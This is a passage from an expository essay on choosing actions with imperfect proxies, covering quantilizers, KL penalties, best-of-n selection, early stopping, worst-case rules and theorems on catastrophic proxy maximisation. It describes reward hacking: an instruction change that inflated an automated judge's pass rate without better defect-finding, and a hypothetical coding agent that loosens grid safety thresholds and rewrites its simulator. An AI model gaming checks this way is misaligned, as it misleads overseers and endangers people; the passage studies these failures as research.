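When the compromise is added, it wins with an expected value of 0.9, and it also scores 0.9 on the true function. Any plan that beats it must still score well on the true function. Such a plan needs an expected value above 0.9, and the second and third functions can contribute at most 0.6, so the true function must contribute more than 0.3, which requires a score above 0.75. In general, if some plan scores c on every function, the plan with the highest expected value scores at least 1 − (1 − c)/w on a function with weight w. When c is 0.9, any weight above 0.1 guarantees a score above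 zero.

Much therefore depends on whether good compromises exist. Armstrong expects them when goals only compete for resources that have diminishing returns. They are rarer when goals oppose each other, as when one goal is to keep people happy and another is solely to eliminate suffering. Small errors in the weights can then change the choice from one extreme to the other.

Demski worries that a powerful search will find strange plans that score far above anything normally achievable on many of the functions. Suppose it finds one that scores 10 on the second and third functions and 0 on the true one. Armstrong proposes rescaling functions that reach extreme values so that all the functions share a common range, though he says every standard method has small distortions. If rescaling divides the second and third functions by 10, the strange plan has an expected value of 0.6. But the compromise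 now scores only 0.09 on each of those functions, and its expected value drops to 0.41. Rescaling keeps one function from dominating the others, but maximising expected value still selects the strange plan, which scores 0 on the true function.

Armstrong's other reply is stronger here. If neglecting the true goal would be a disaster, so that the true function assigns it −5 instead of 0, the strange plan's expected value falls to −1.4. Demski also mentions the option of multiplying the functions together, each raised to the power of its weight, instead of adding them. A plan that scores 0 on any function then scores 0 overall. This is closer to maximising expected value than it seems, because maximising the product is the same as maximising the weighted average of the logarithms. Since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, this method amounts to assuming that completely neglecting any candidate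 goal is infinitely bad, even if its weight is one in a million.

### Approximations fitted to the decision

A chooser with a good prior and likelihood may still be unable to calculate the posterior. The usual solution is to replace it with a simpler distribution, such as a normal one, that matches it as closely as possible overall. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, argued that overall closeness is the wrong goal because it takes no account of the decision. They proposed *loss-calibrated inference*, which fits the approximation to the decision it will be used for.

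*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) uses the example of a nuclear reactor to illustrate the problem. An operator has a few noisy temperature readings and must decide whether to shut the reactor down. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one above the melting point. The best-fitting normal distribution covers the large peak and largely misses the small one.

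Suppose a needless shutdown loses 1 unit of value and a meltdown in a running reactor loses 100. If the true posterior gives a 5 per cent chance of meltdown, leaving the reactor on loses 5 units on average and shutting it down loses 0.95. If the approximation gives a 0.5 per cent chance, leaving it on appears to lose 0.5 units on average and shutting it down about 1. The operator therefore leaves it on and loses about 4 units more on average than by shutting it down, although the approximation is off by only a few percentage points.

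Loss-calibrated methods approximate the posterior multiplied by the utility of the action under consideration, so outcomes with a large effect on the choice count for more. Morais and Pillow build on *expectation propagation*, which treats the posterior as a product of the prior and one factor for each observation, and replaces these factors one at a time with simpler ones. Their version adds a factor for the utility and picks the best action again each time it updates that factor. In the reactor example, it chose to shut down the reactor, while two standard methods and an earlier loss-calibrated one left it on. The gains were modest in simulated classification tasks where one kind of mistake carried a larger penalty than the other.

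Their measure of success is the shortfall, calculated as if the chooser's model were correct. If her prior wrongly gives a meltdown zero probability, the exact posterior does too, so approximating it more closely won't help her.

### When the model itself is wrong

Statistical models often make assumptions that nobody fully believes, such as linear relationships or identical effects in every school. With enough data, estimates from a wrong model still converge, usually to the parameter values that make the model fit best, which econometricians call *pseudo-true*. Deciding as if these values were true is naive maximisation with a wrong model. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian would make the same decisions. They assume unlimited data to separate this problem from sampling uncertainty.

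Suppose the head's model implies that, with unlimited data, two ways of comparing schools give the same answer for F's effect. In fact one gives 2 months and the other 6, so the model is wrong. If the two comparisons count equally, the best-fitting effect is 4 months, which minimises the total squared error at 2² + 2² = 8.

A Bayesian will conclude that the effect is 4 months if she was convinced beforehand that the model's errors were tiny and that larger ones were extremely improbable. An effect of 5 months would mean a total squared error of 3² + 1² = 10, which is vastly less likely under her prior than the total of 8 for an effect of 4 months. She has to keep believing that the errors are as small as the data allow, even after learning that the model is badly wrong.

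The result is fragile. Suppose she also gives some small fixed probability to a broader range of errors. The smaller she otherwise takes the errors to be, the more the broader range dominates her posterior, which leaves her uncertain about the effect again. Heavy tails in her beliefs about the errors can do the same. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson conclude that best-fitting values are relevant to decisions only in special cases, because the assumption of negligible errors is hard to justify in many economic applications.

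They also offer an interval in place of a falsely precise estimate. If the model's errors average zero and, on a suitable scale, every combination with the same total squared error is equally likely, the two methods err in opposite directions half the time. So before the head sees the estimates, there is an even chance that the true effect will lie between them. If the estimates are 2 and 6 months, the 50 per cent interval is 2 to 6 months. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −21 to 29 months, so the head learns very little from two methods that disagree, though more methods would narrow the interval.

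The interval widens as the estimates move apart, but with some cautious methods it narrows. If the head instead assumes that the total squared error is at most 10, estimates of 2 and 6 allow effects between 3 and 5 months, whereas two estimates of 4 would have allowed effects from about 1.8 to 6.2 months. Her answer therefore becomes more precise as the data contradict her model more clearly.

Another common response to a doubtful model is to give the data less weight. *Generalised Bayesian* methods replace the likelihood with a penalty for poor fit, multiplied by a *learning rate*. The user must set this rate, which ordinary Bayesian updating fixes at one. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that, unless the penalty comes from a likelihood, the result is a decision rule and not a set of beliefs.

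In the head's case, a low learning rate makes her more cautious but doesn't lead her to the right choice. Lowering the rate has the same effect as increasing the error variances of N and F in the same proportion. If she believes, as before, that N's error variance is 1, N stays ahead of F at every rate. Once the rate falls below one eleventh, N drops below the default, D. She then switches from N to D without ever choosing F, and her shortfall rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

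## Methods that optimise less or guard against the worst

The head who wrongly thinks that N's error variance is 1 takes N and falls 0.6 short of the benchmark. If she instead tossed a coin between her two highest-rated programmes, N and F, her choice would be worth 0.9 on average and her shortfall would be 0.3. She would halve her shortfall by following her beliefs less closely, without correcting them.

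Under φ, the coin toss still cannot beat taking F, so this doesn't contradict the optimality proof. But naive maximisation is optimal only under φ̃, so a lottery does better whenever its average value under φ is higher than the naive choice's value.

That condition often fails. Averaged over all the scores the head might have received, a coin toss between the two highest scorers among F, N and D is worth only 0.39, compared with 0.53 for taking the highest scorer and about 0.58 for naive maximisation with the wrong variance. The coin toss does better in her case because N's score is extreme.

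### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* generalises the coin toss. It needs a *base distribution*, γ, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely an experienced head would be to choose it. The chooser ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. The head's coin toss is a quantilizer with three equally likely programmes and q = 2/3. When q is 1, the quantilizer samples from the whole of γ. As q approaches 0, it becomes a proxy maximiser restricted to actions with positive probability under γ.

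Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, summarises her results. Her main result is a limit on any harm that the proxy leaves out.

Let c(a) be a cost that is never negative, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. The top fraction has a total base probability of q, so rescaling it to 1 multiplies each probability in it by 1/q. All other actions get a probability of 0. Therefore Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, and

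E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a) = E_γ[c] / q.

For example, if one in a thousand of the choices experienced heads make would close the school, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 closes it at most one time in a hundred. This limit holds even if nobody knows which choices those are. A proxy maximiser has no such limit, because the action with the highest score might be one of them.

MIRI adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense. Suppose no action may have more than 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the highest average proxy value under this limit by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, and so on until the total reaches 1.

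*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) has a similar bound for an agent that sees false rewards in some states. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9 out of 1, but 10 of them have a true reward of 0. An agent that spreads its time evenly over the 100 states averages at least 0.81, while one that seeks the highest visible reward could end up in one of those 10 and get nothing.

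### How selective to be

Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, asks which assumptions make quantilizing the right choice. If the proxy never underrates an action, and overrates actions drawn from γ by at most k on average, then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least E_Q[U] − k/q.

If the proxy values in γ are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the top fraction q averages 10 − 5q. With k = 0.2, the guarantees are as follows.

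| q | Average proxy value | Largest possible average overestimate | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 9.75 | 4 | 5.75 |
| 0.02 | 9.9 | 10 | −0.1 |

The best q is 0.2. With a more reliable proxy (k = 0.05), the best q would be 0.1 and the guarantee would rise to 9. No other kind of rule has a better guarantee under these assumptions, because an adversary could place the hidden harm on the actions the rule favours most. Quantilizing is in this sense a worst-case method, although it looks like a way of trying less hard.

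The guarantee depends on the proxy including every benefit. Suppose hidden losses are at most 4 for any action, but hidden gains have no limit. One ordinary action with an enormous hidden gain could then offset losses of 4 throughout the top fifth, and the average over γ would still look acceptable. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 then guarantees only 9 − 4 = 5, while maximising the proxy guarantees more, at 10 − 4 = 6. If hidden losses could reach 8, imitation would have the best guarantee, at 4.8. If neither losses nor gains have a limit, only imitation guarantees anything.

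Carey thinks the unlimited case is the right model for fully general tasks, since their effects can spread far. Quantilizing suits narrower tasks that meet several conditions. Doing somewhat better than a person must be enough. People must have put everything important into either the proxy or their own behaviour, and the system must not make large unnoticed benefits rarer. The proxy must also rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation.

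To choose q this way, the head needs a figure for k. In its *AISC team report*, the AI Safety Camp team says it began by looking for variations on the quantilizer, following the intuition that uncertainty about goals can justify softer optimisation. One variation sets q by testing the whole belief distribution φ̃. The chooser samples ordinary actions from γ, finds their true values, and measures how surprising those values are under φ̃, in bits. If the true values come in discrete steps, surprise is never negative, so the quantilizer's guarantee applies to it. Suppose the average surprise is at most 1 bit, the surprise at an event with probability one half. Then the average among the top tenth of actions is at most 10 bits, the surprise at an event with probability about one in a thousand.

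The chooser next considers every value function that fits this weaker limit and picks the lottery over actions that has the highest worst-case value. The better φ̃ does in the test, the more selective she can be. The chosen lottery is not always a quantilizer, because it may leave out the highest-rated actions if their estimates are too uncertain, much as the benchmark chooser passes over a score that probably came from a careless trial.

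This bases q on evidence, but someone has to find the true values of ordinary actions, and a small sample can easily miss a rare, disastrous error. A loose limit on surprise is safer, but the chooser then does little more than imitate.

### Where the base distribution comes from

The results so far take the base distribution γ as given, and MIRI warns that they depend strongly on it. Suppose a catalogue lists programme N in two editions with the same score. A head who tosses a coin between the top two entries will now get N every time, for an expected value of 0.6. The guarantee still holds, but it is relative to a γ that depends on how many editions the publisher issued.

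Human behaviour is the usual suggestion for γ, because people seldom do anything disastrous in ordinary work. But a very accurate model of one person would predict their choice almost with certainty, and a quantilizer based on it could only copy them. A less accurate model gives some probability to things the person would never do. If it gives 1 per cent to absurd plans that happen to score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose only from those plans. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

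Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If a chooser samples from the top tenth ten times in a row, a particular sequence of actions can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under γ. This matters little if each action does separate harm, because the total harm is at most ten times the base total. But if the harm comes from the combination, as when ten reasonable cuts together leave a school without a library, the guarantee is useless. The chooser could quantilize over complete plans instead, which restores the factor of ten but requires a base distribution over plans.

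### Penalties for leaving a base policy

Another approach lets the chooser depart from γ as far as she likes, but charges her for the distance. She picks the lottery P that maximises

E_P[U] − KL(P‖γ) / λ.

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average under P of log(P(a)/γ(a)). It is 0 when P equals γ and grows as P puts more probability on actions that are rare under γ. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to γ(a)·e^(λU(a)). As λ increases from 0, the chooser moves from following γ towards maximising the proxy.

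The penalty uses the sizes of the scores, while the quantilizer uses only their order. If F, N and D are equally likely under γ, choosing at random is worth 0.77. With the penalty, the value is 0.75 at λ = 0.1 and 0.61 at λ = 1. All three values are higher than the 0.6 a head gets by taking N outright, but N's score is so large that giving the sizes of the scores any weight is worse than choosing at random. The quantilizer gets 0.9 because it treats N's score of 6 the same as a score of 1.6.

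A limit on KL also limits how much worse the proxy can become, but doesn't guarantee that the true value will rise. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if all errors lie in a range of width M, the average error under P differs from the average under γ by at most M·√(KL/2). With M = 1 and KL = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.1.

A shorter distance also doesn't always mean less risk. In Wahi's counterexample, three outputs are equally likely and all worth nothing, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. Raising the first output's probability to 0.7 gives a KL divergence of 0.28 and reduces the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the second output's probability to 0.4 instead gives a KL divergence of only 0.013 but increases the average overestimate to 0.4. A penalty on distance protects a chooser only if the proxy's errors lie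 far from γ.

The penalty also works only if the errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues showed that, in that case, relaxing the penalty lets the true value rise without limit. To see why it fails when the tails are heavy, suppose that under γ a score above x has probability 1/x³. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to actions that score above a million raises the average score by about 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.03. In the other 999 cases out of 1,000, the chooser does what she would have done anyway, so the true value hardly changes.

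Carey objects to a related method that picks the single action with the best combination of proxy value and base probability. The method always picks the same action, and that action could have a hidden harm. When there are many possible actions, this harm can be enormous without much affecting the average harm over γ.

### Best-of-n selection

*Best-of-n* selection draws n actions from γ and takes the one with the highest proxy value. It is common with language models, where a system writes several answers and returns the one that an automated judge scores highest. An action a can be chosen only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most n·γ(a). The expected value of any non-negative cost is therefore at most n times its expected value under γ, the same guarantee as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

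Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can produce five outputs, and two proxies make different mistakes about them.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common one, a. Without any selection, the average true reward is 0.31.

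If Fᵢ is the base probability of an output that scores no higher than output i, then best-of-n returns i with probability Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ. With proxy A, this gives the following averages.

| Draws, n | Average score on proxy A | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first few draws help because output c is much more common than d or e. After about eight draws, d and e appear often enough to displace it. With 87 or more draws, the result is worse than with no selection.

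The KL penalty follows a similar course, with true reward peaking at about 0.67 and falling to 0.40 when λ is 20. Wahi also tried a method restricted to shifting probability along one fixed direction by a limited amount, as a rough stand-in for editing a model's instructions. It finished at 0.60 because it could not move all the probability to e. A quantilizer would do better than either, averaging 0.73 with q = 1/8 and 0.79 with q = 0.2, when it returns only c, d and e.

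Optimising less hardly helps with proxy B. Best-of-n and the KL penalty both reduce the true reward from the start. The restricted method scores 0.87 on the proxy but has a true reward of 0.04. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always returns a, which has no true value. Its guarantee allows twice the loss of the base distribution, but the worst choice already has a probability of one half under that distribution.

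A chooser who knew the true rewards would return c and get 0.9 whichever proxy she saw, so she would not need to limit her optimisation. Someone who knows only the proxy cannot tell which of the two situations she is in, so she cannot tell from the scores alone whether 8 draws would be better than 1.

### Stopping before things get worse

*Early stopping* means improving the proxy for only a limited time. Neth considers a natural rule, which is to continue until things start to get worse. In his example of happiness and beauty, the proxy maximiser would then stop at a value of 6 or 6.58, depending on where she starts, instead of 4.25.

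The rule works only if the head can see the true value, or at least see it fall, and if the harm up to that point is small or reversible. A head who makes one choice without a trial cannot use it. The rule can also lead her to stop too early when a change makes things worse at first, such as a new timetable that causes a month of confusion and then works well.

In the best-of-n example, the score on proxy A rises from 0.78 to 0.95 between 8 and 100 draws, while the true reward falls from 0.68 to 0.29. Wahi points out that, in general, the true reward may start to fall before the proxy levels off, so a stopping rule needs separate evidence about quality.

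Experimenters have therefore begun to score systems on a second measure that is not used in the optimisation. Wahi cites Gao and colleagues (2023) for the familiar case, in which a model's score under a learned reward model keeps rising while an independent measure of quality improves and then declines. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), whom Wahi also cites, found that under different conditions, selecting among outputs can instead make quality rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

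Wahi's own case comes from a commercial system that looks for defects and explains its findings. A change to its instructions raised the share of explanations that an automated judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new instructions used vocabulary that the judge tended to reward, and the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same. This is one developer's account of one system, without a controlled comparison. It is still a difficulty for Neth's rule, which would have let the process continue because nothing got worse. A stricter rule that accepts a change only if the independent measure improves would have rejected this one.

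The independent measure can also become a proxy. If a developer tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best independent score, that score will probably overstate the version's true value because of the optimiser's curse. Wahi recommends keeping a final set of test cases that nobody has used for any earlier decision.

### Choosing for the worst case

A chooser who doubts φ̃ can also use Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which is to take the action with the highest worst-case expected value across a set of belief distributions. If φ is in the set, the expected true value of her choice under φ is at least that worst-case value. How well she does compared with naive maximisation depends on which distributions she includes. In the table, the head is unsure only of the error variances.

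| Error variances she considers | Lowest value of N | Lowest value of F | Value of D | Choice | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N from 1 to 9, F 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.50 | F | 0 |
| N from 1 to 3, F 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.50 | N | 0.6 |
| N from 1 to 20, F from 0.25 to 4 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.50 | D | 0.7 |

In the first row, the worst case for N happens to be the truth, and she makes the best choice. In the second, the set leaves out the true variance of 9, so caution doesn't help. In the third, the set includes the truth along with much worse possibilities, so she chooses the default and does worse than the naive maximiser.

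A practical version has several judges score every option and prefers an option they all rate fairly well to one that only a single judge rates highly. Wahi warns that different judges may make the same mistakes. If they all favour long answers or familiar phrases, even their lowest score will be too high for answers with those features, and repeated optimisation will find such answers.

### When more capability makes things worse

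These methods give up some of the proxy's value to reduce the harm from its errors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which a capable agent has to hold back because maximising almost any proxy would be disastrous.

In their model, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. A designer who cannot write down the true reward gives the agent a proxy reward instead. The agent learns exactly how its environment turns policies into outcomes, then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, whatever the agent did to reach it. The model has two baselines:

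- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the highest expected true reward of any policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained robot is a typical case. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the highest expected true reward from maximising a reward function that contains no information about the true one, with full knowledge of the environment. A superbly capable robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal.

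Marklund and colleagues focus on environments where V̄ is close to 0 and V₀ is far above it. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀. V† must be at least V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline.

Their main theorem says how much information a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the possible environments. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome. If maximising the proxy r̂ gives an expected true reward of at least V†, the information it carries about the true reward r* satisfies

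I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2),

where D(x‖y) = x·log₂(x/y) + (1 − x)·log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The quantity I is the *mutual information*, measured in bits, and a designer who uses fixed-length messages needs at least I bits to convey the proxy. With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a billion, conveying the proxy takes at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

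A simple case explains the factor 1/p. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy has to be reliable for the highest-scoring outcomes in every group. In effect, the designer has to specify a good outcome for each group, and each one takes D bits.

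The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. This is a strong assumption, since people judge most new situations by their resemblance to old ones. A second theorem relaxes it by allowing known classes of outcomes, where all outcomes in a class have the same reward. The bound has the same form, but p is now the highest attainability of any class.

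Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because an agent that can reach one outcome in a class can probably reach the others too. The change could be large if the outcomes were attainable independently of one another. In a class of a million outcomes, each attainable one time in a million, the agent could then reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and the factor 1/p would drop from a million to 1.6.

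Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The proxy counts power cuts and passed simulation tests, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrites the simulator. They suggest that specifying one good outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes. For D to reach a terabyte when V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion). The theorem is sound, but these sizes are guesses.

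A third theorem, called *Goldilocks' Law*, supports limited optimisation. The agent starts from an even lottery over the best uninformed policies and maximises the proxy with a KL penalty for departing from that lottery. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of these uninformed policies may turn out better than others. Then, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ let the agent do better than V₀.

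The proxy in the proof is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent noise. When λ is 0, the agent gets V₀. Raising λ slightly moves probability towards policies with higher proxy rewards, which are slightly better on average. The initial gain is proportional to how much the true values of the starting policies vary. The proof shows that a useful combination exists, but it doesn't show how to find λ or that a designer's actual proxy will work. With the head's scores for F, N and D, for example, every positive λ was worse than λ = 0.

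None of this counts against the benchmark rule. A benchmark chooser who knew the environment and the proxy could ignore both and follow the best uninformed policy, so her expected true reward is at least V₀. The catastrophic agent has the same information but ends up below V₀, so it must be using it badly.

The theorem applies even if the proxy is well calibrated, meaning that the proxy reward of every outcome is the correct average of its true reward, given everything in the designer's message. The agent still fails to use the evidence in the environment. Because V₀ is far above V̄, ordinary policies must lead to much better outcomes than arbitrary goals do. The fact that an ordinary policy leads to some outcome is therefore evidence that the outcome is good. The agent uses its knowledge of the environment to work out how to reach outcomes, but never to revise its estimate of what they are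 worth.

Suppose nine policies in ten are safe but only one outcome in a thousand is, and the proxy contains no information. The proxy maximiser picks the reachable outcome with the highest proxy score, which is safe one time in a thousand. A benchmark chooser would be safe at least nine times in ten, since she could run the first policy on the list. To do so, she needs a belief distribution that connects what policies do with what outcomes are worth. Marklund and colleagues propose that agents keep learning about people's preferences while they act, which would give them some evidence about this connection, but their theorems cover only objectives that are fixed in advance.
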